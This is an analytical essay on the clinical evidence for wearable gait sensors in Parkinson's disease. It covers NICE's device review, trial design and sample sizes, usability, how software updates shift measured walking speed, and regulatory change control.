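The experts expected gait measures to play a relevant role in clinical decisions within one to five years, and identified the lack of clear reference values as the main obstacle. A neurologist who reads that a 70-year-old with Parkinson's walks at 0.85 m/s at home needs to know what is usual for such a patient before using the number to make a decision. The framework is a sensible list of uses to test, but all twelve experts belonged to the consortium that develops the measures, and their agreement is not evidence that any patient has benefited.

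In its review, NICE found only three studies that had compared patients whose doctors used a device with patients whose doctors did not. Two were small randomised trials of Kinesia 360. In one, doctors used it to adjust the dose of rotigotine, a Parkinson's drug. The largest study, by Woodrow and colleagues in 2020, tested the PKG, which measures slowness and involuntary movement at the wrist rather than gait. Patients in the PKG group improved significantly on the standard Parkinson's rating scale and on a quality-of-life questionnaire.

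That is the most encouraging result in the guidance, but whether a patient's doctor used the PKG depended on the clinic, so better clinics, or clinics in healthier areas, could have produced the same difference. Patients also wore the device every five weeks, far more often than the NHS could manage, and both groups had more check-ups than usual. The result also provides little evidence that STAT-ON benefits patients. NICE's reviewers warned that a benefit from one device cannot be assumed for another, because the sensors and algorithms differ.

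In their economic model, Chaudhuri and colleagues converted Woodrow's rating-scale scores into Hoehn and Yahr stages and calculated that the PKG would save £17,362. They assumed, without evidence, that the benefit would last five years and fade only slightly after that. In Woodrow's study, the effect on Hoehn and Yahr stage was −0.044 with a standard error of 0.097, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to +0.15 and includes zero. In the model that NICE commissioned, the PKG cost more than standard care.

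In studies of the PKG, doctors changed the care of between 31.8% and 79% of patients after seeing a report, so how often reports lead to a change in treatment is very uncertain. A changed prescription does not necessarily benefit the patient, since a higher dose that relieves slowness can also cause involuntary movements.

Trials of utility have to be large partly because only some patients benefit from the report. Suppose a report changes treatment for 40% of patients, and half of those improve by five points on a scale. The average gain across all patients is one point. If individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, a trial needs about 1,600 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. If every patient improved by five points, 64 per group would be enough. A trial can reduce the number needed by enrolling only patients whose treatment is likely to need changing.

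Rodríguez-Molinero (2021) set out a stronger test of STAT-ON in the protocol for MoMoPa-EC, a Spanish trial that randomly assigns neurologists, rather than patients, to different ways of monitoring. This is called a cluster-randomised trial. It prevents a neurologist from learning something from one patient's sensor report and applying it to a patient who is supposed to receive ordinary care. The price is that patients of the same neurologist tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information:

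increase in sample size = 1 + (patients per neurologist − 1) × correlation between them

With five patients per neurologist and a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of patients who share a neurologist, the trial needs 20% more patients than it would without that correlation. The protocol describes the trial as single-blind, which helps most if the person assessing the patients is blinded. Patients who know that a sensor is guiding their treatment may report feeling better for that reason alone.

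### Usability for patients and staff

A device that works in a supervised study can fail in care because nobody is there to correct mistakes. The FDA suggests interviewing patients to see how they interpret the instructions, and combining this with pilot testing. If people will wear a device for a long time, developers should also check whether they keep using it properly as they tire of it. Feedback can also distort the measurement. A patient who sees a daily step count may walk more in the week before an appointment, and the doctor would then mistake the effect of the display for an effect of the drug.

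Small usability tests find common mistakes better than rare ones. With 15 participants, the chance of seeing a mistake at least once is

1 − (1 − share of users who make it)¹⁵

which is 79% for a mistake that one user in ten makes, but only 54% for one in twenty. If the mistake is wearing the belt upside down, even one in twenty would matter in a large clinic.

Clinicians also have to learn to use these devices. Staff can learn Kinesia 360 in about 30 minutes and STAT-ON in 90. The PKG's manufacturer advises reading 15 to 20 reports to become proficient, which would take a neurologist who sees two reports a month about 8 to 10 months. Usability evidence should therefore include whether doctors draw the right conclusions from reports, as well as tests of the strap and charger.

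NICE also noted that the devices may not suit people who are very frail, use a wheelchair, or have cognitive impairment or missing limbs. Some of these patients find it hardest to describe their symptoms and could gain most from a sensor if someone helps them use it.

### When a better algorithm changes the number

Software updates can change a gait measure more than a disease does in several years. *Lumbar Acceleration Gait Estimation* (Adamowicz, 2025) compared two versions of Pfizer's open-source software for a single lower-back sensor. Forty healthy adults and 40 healthy children walked at slow, natural and fast speeds on a pressure-sensing walkway.

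The old version detected heel contact from the smoothed vertical acceleration, whose peak does not coincide with the actual contact. The new one uses the forward-backward acceleration and adapts its smoothing to how fast the person is stepping. These changes more than halved the timing error. The ICCs for the final gait measures rose from 0.50–0.74 to 0.81–0.90, and the average difference in walking speed from the walkway fell from 0.065–0.230 m/s to 0.00–0.03 m/s.

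The improvement is large, but so far it has been shown only in healthy people in a laboratory, and Adamowicz leaves testing in patients to future work. The final comparison also included the 33 people whose data had guided the changes, which probably makes the new version look slightly better than it is.

The update creates a problem for a clinic even if the new readings are more accurate. Suppose the old version reads 0.15 m/s too low and the new one is exact.

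| | True speed | Software | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.00 m/s | Old | 0.85 m/s |
| July | 0.90 m/s | New | 0.90 m/s |
| Change | −0.10 m/s | | +0.05 m/s |

A software update that raises measured walking speed can make a patient who has slowed down appear to have improved. In a randomised trial, an update on a single date affects both groups, so comparing them partly protects the result. A doctor who compares a patient's new readings with their earlier ones has no such protection. The update also makes any cut-off based on old readings wrong, such as the speed below which a clinic refers people to physiotherapy.

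Adding a constant to the old readings would not fix this, because the old version's error ranged from 0.065 to 0.230 m/s. The best solution is to keep the raw acceleration data and run the new version on all of it, so that the January and July speeds come from the same software. If the clinic has kept only the weekly speeds, the manufacturer can run both versions on a sample of recordings and publish how the difference varies with speed and age. If neither is possible, the clinic has to start a new baseline. For a learned score, running both versions would show that they disagree, but without a reference it would be hard to tell which was right.

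### From ActiMyo to Syde

Hardware also changes. All the data behind the SV95C qualification came from the ActiMyo device, which Sysnav has since replaced with a smaller one called Syde. Some patients had disliked how ActiMyo looked, and it was too big for younger children. A footnote to the European Medicines Agency's opinion gives the case for treating the two devices as comparable. Their core sensors are the same or have identical part references, and Sysnav has stockpiled these sensors so that later batches will perform similarly.

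This is good evidence that both devices measure motion equally well on a test bench, but the footnote gives no results from patients wearing both at once. A lighter unit with a different strap could sit or wobble differently on a child's ankle. Having children walk with both devices for an afternoon would show whether it does.

Sysnav also records every change to its processing software and then checks that results differ by no more than the computer's rounding error. This check works well for maintenance, such as moving the code to a new computer, but a change like Pfizer's, which was meant to alter the results, would fail it. For an improvement, the manufacturer needs to compare both versions with a reference measure and tell users how much the readings will change.

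### Planned changes and monitoring after release

A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new FDA submission, which discourages frequent retraining. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects and risks they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider set out in advance and that the initial assessment covered.

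For a gait device, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the stride-length model with more recordings from people who use walking frames. It could require an average walking-speed error below 0.05 m/s at every level of disability, and a shift of no more than 0.02 m/s from the previous version. If the retrained model failed either requirement, the old version would stay in use. The plan could not allow the manufacturer to turn a walking-speed monitor into a test for Parkinson's, because that would change the intended use.

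In a drug trial, the FDA expects sponsors to make sure that software updates, including those to a phone's operating system, do not affect the measure. If there is any doubt, sponsors can validate the measure again with earlier recordings or a new study. Clinics cannot easily do this, so the manufacturer has to monitor for problems after release.

Complaints are a poor way to detect bias in measured gait speed, since neither patient nor doctor can see that a reading is 0.04 m/s too high. Pooled data can reveal it. If one person's speed typically varies by 0.10 m/s from week to week, the average change across 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.003 m/s, so a sudden shift of 0.04 m/s would stand out. Cold weather could also cause a shift, so the manufacturer could give the update to a random half of users first and compare the two groups.

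An error that affects only a few users would barely change the overall average. If an update misread walking speed by 0.20 m/s only for the 2% of users who walk with a frame, the average would move by 0.004 m/s. The manufacturer therefore has to monitor such groups separately, and can do so only if it knows who belongs to them.

### Early use or waiting for outcome trials

NICE's case for early use starts with the weaknesses of current care. People with Parkinson's should have a review every 6 to 12 months, but do not always get one. Symptoms fluctuate within a day, patients forget them, and a partner may remember them differently. Some NHS centres already used the devices. The experts NICE consulted worried mainly about poor implementation, such as hospitals using sensors to replace face-to-face appointments altogether.

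But early use can also make good evidence harder to obtain. A manufacturer that is already selling to hospitals has less reason to pay for a trial that might show no benefit. Records from ordinary care are also easy to misread, because doctors tend to give sensors to patients when their symptoms are unusually bad, and many of those patients would have improved anyway. The NICE guidance, published in January 2023, has no fixed end date. NICE will review it if new evidence seems likely to change the recommendations, so a lack of evidence could leave a conditional recommendation in place indefinitely.

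Payment terms affect how easily a hospital can stop using a device. At the prices in the guidance, buying PDMonitor outright costs as much as 34 months of subscription. A hospital that buys it and learns a year later that it does not help has lost most of the money. A subscription is the better choice while the benefit is uncertain, even if it costs more in the long run.

The United States is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA plans to let selected digital health devices into a Medicare and Medicaid programme without enforcing all the usual requirements, while it gathers real-world data on their benefits and risks.

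Early use of a device like STAT-ON is defensible if its report supplements an appointment and the doctor can check it against what the patient says. But the NHS could learn far more from early use by randomising the order in which clinics receive the devices. Clinics still waiting would serve as the comparison group, every clinic would eventually get the device, and the rollout need not take longer. The software would have to stay the same throughout the rollout, or the clinics that started last would be testing a different product.

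The case for waiting is stronger when a sensor would replace appointments or when its output is a diagnosis. Replacing an appointment removes a chance for a doctor to notice that the reading is wrong. Someone wrongly told that their gait suggests Parkinson's may live with that possibility for years before a neurologist can rule it out.
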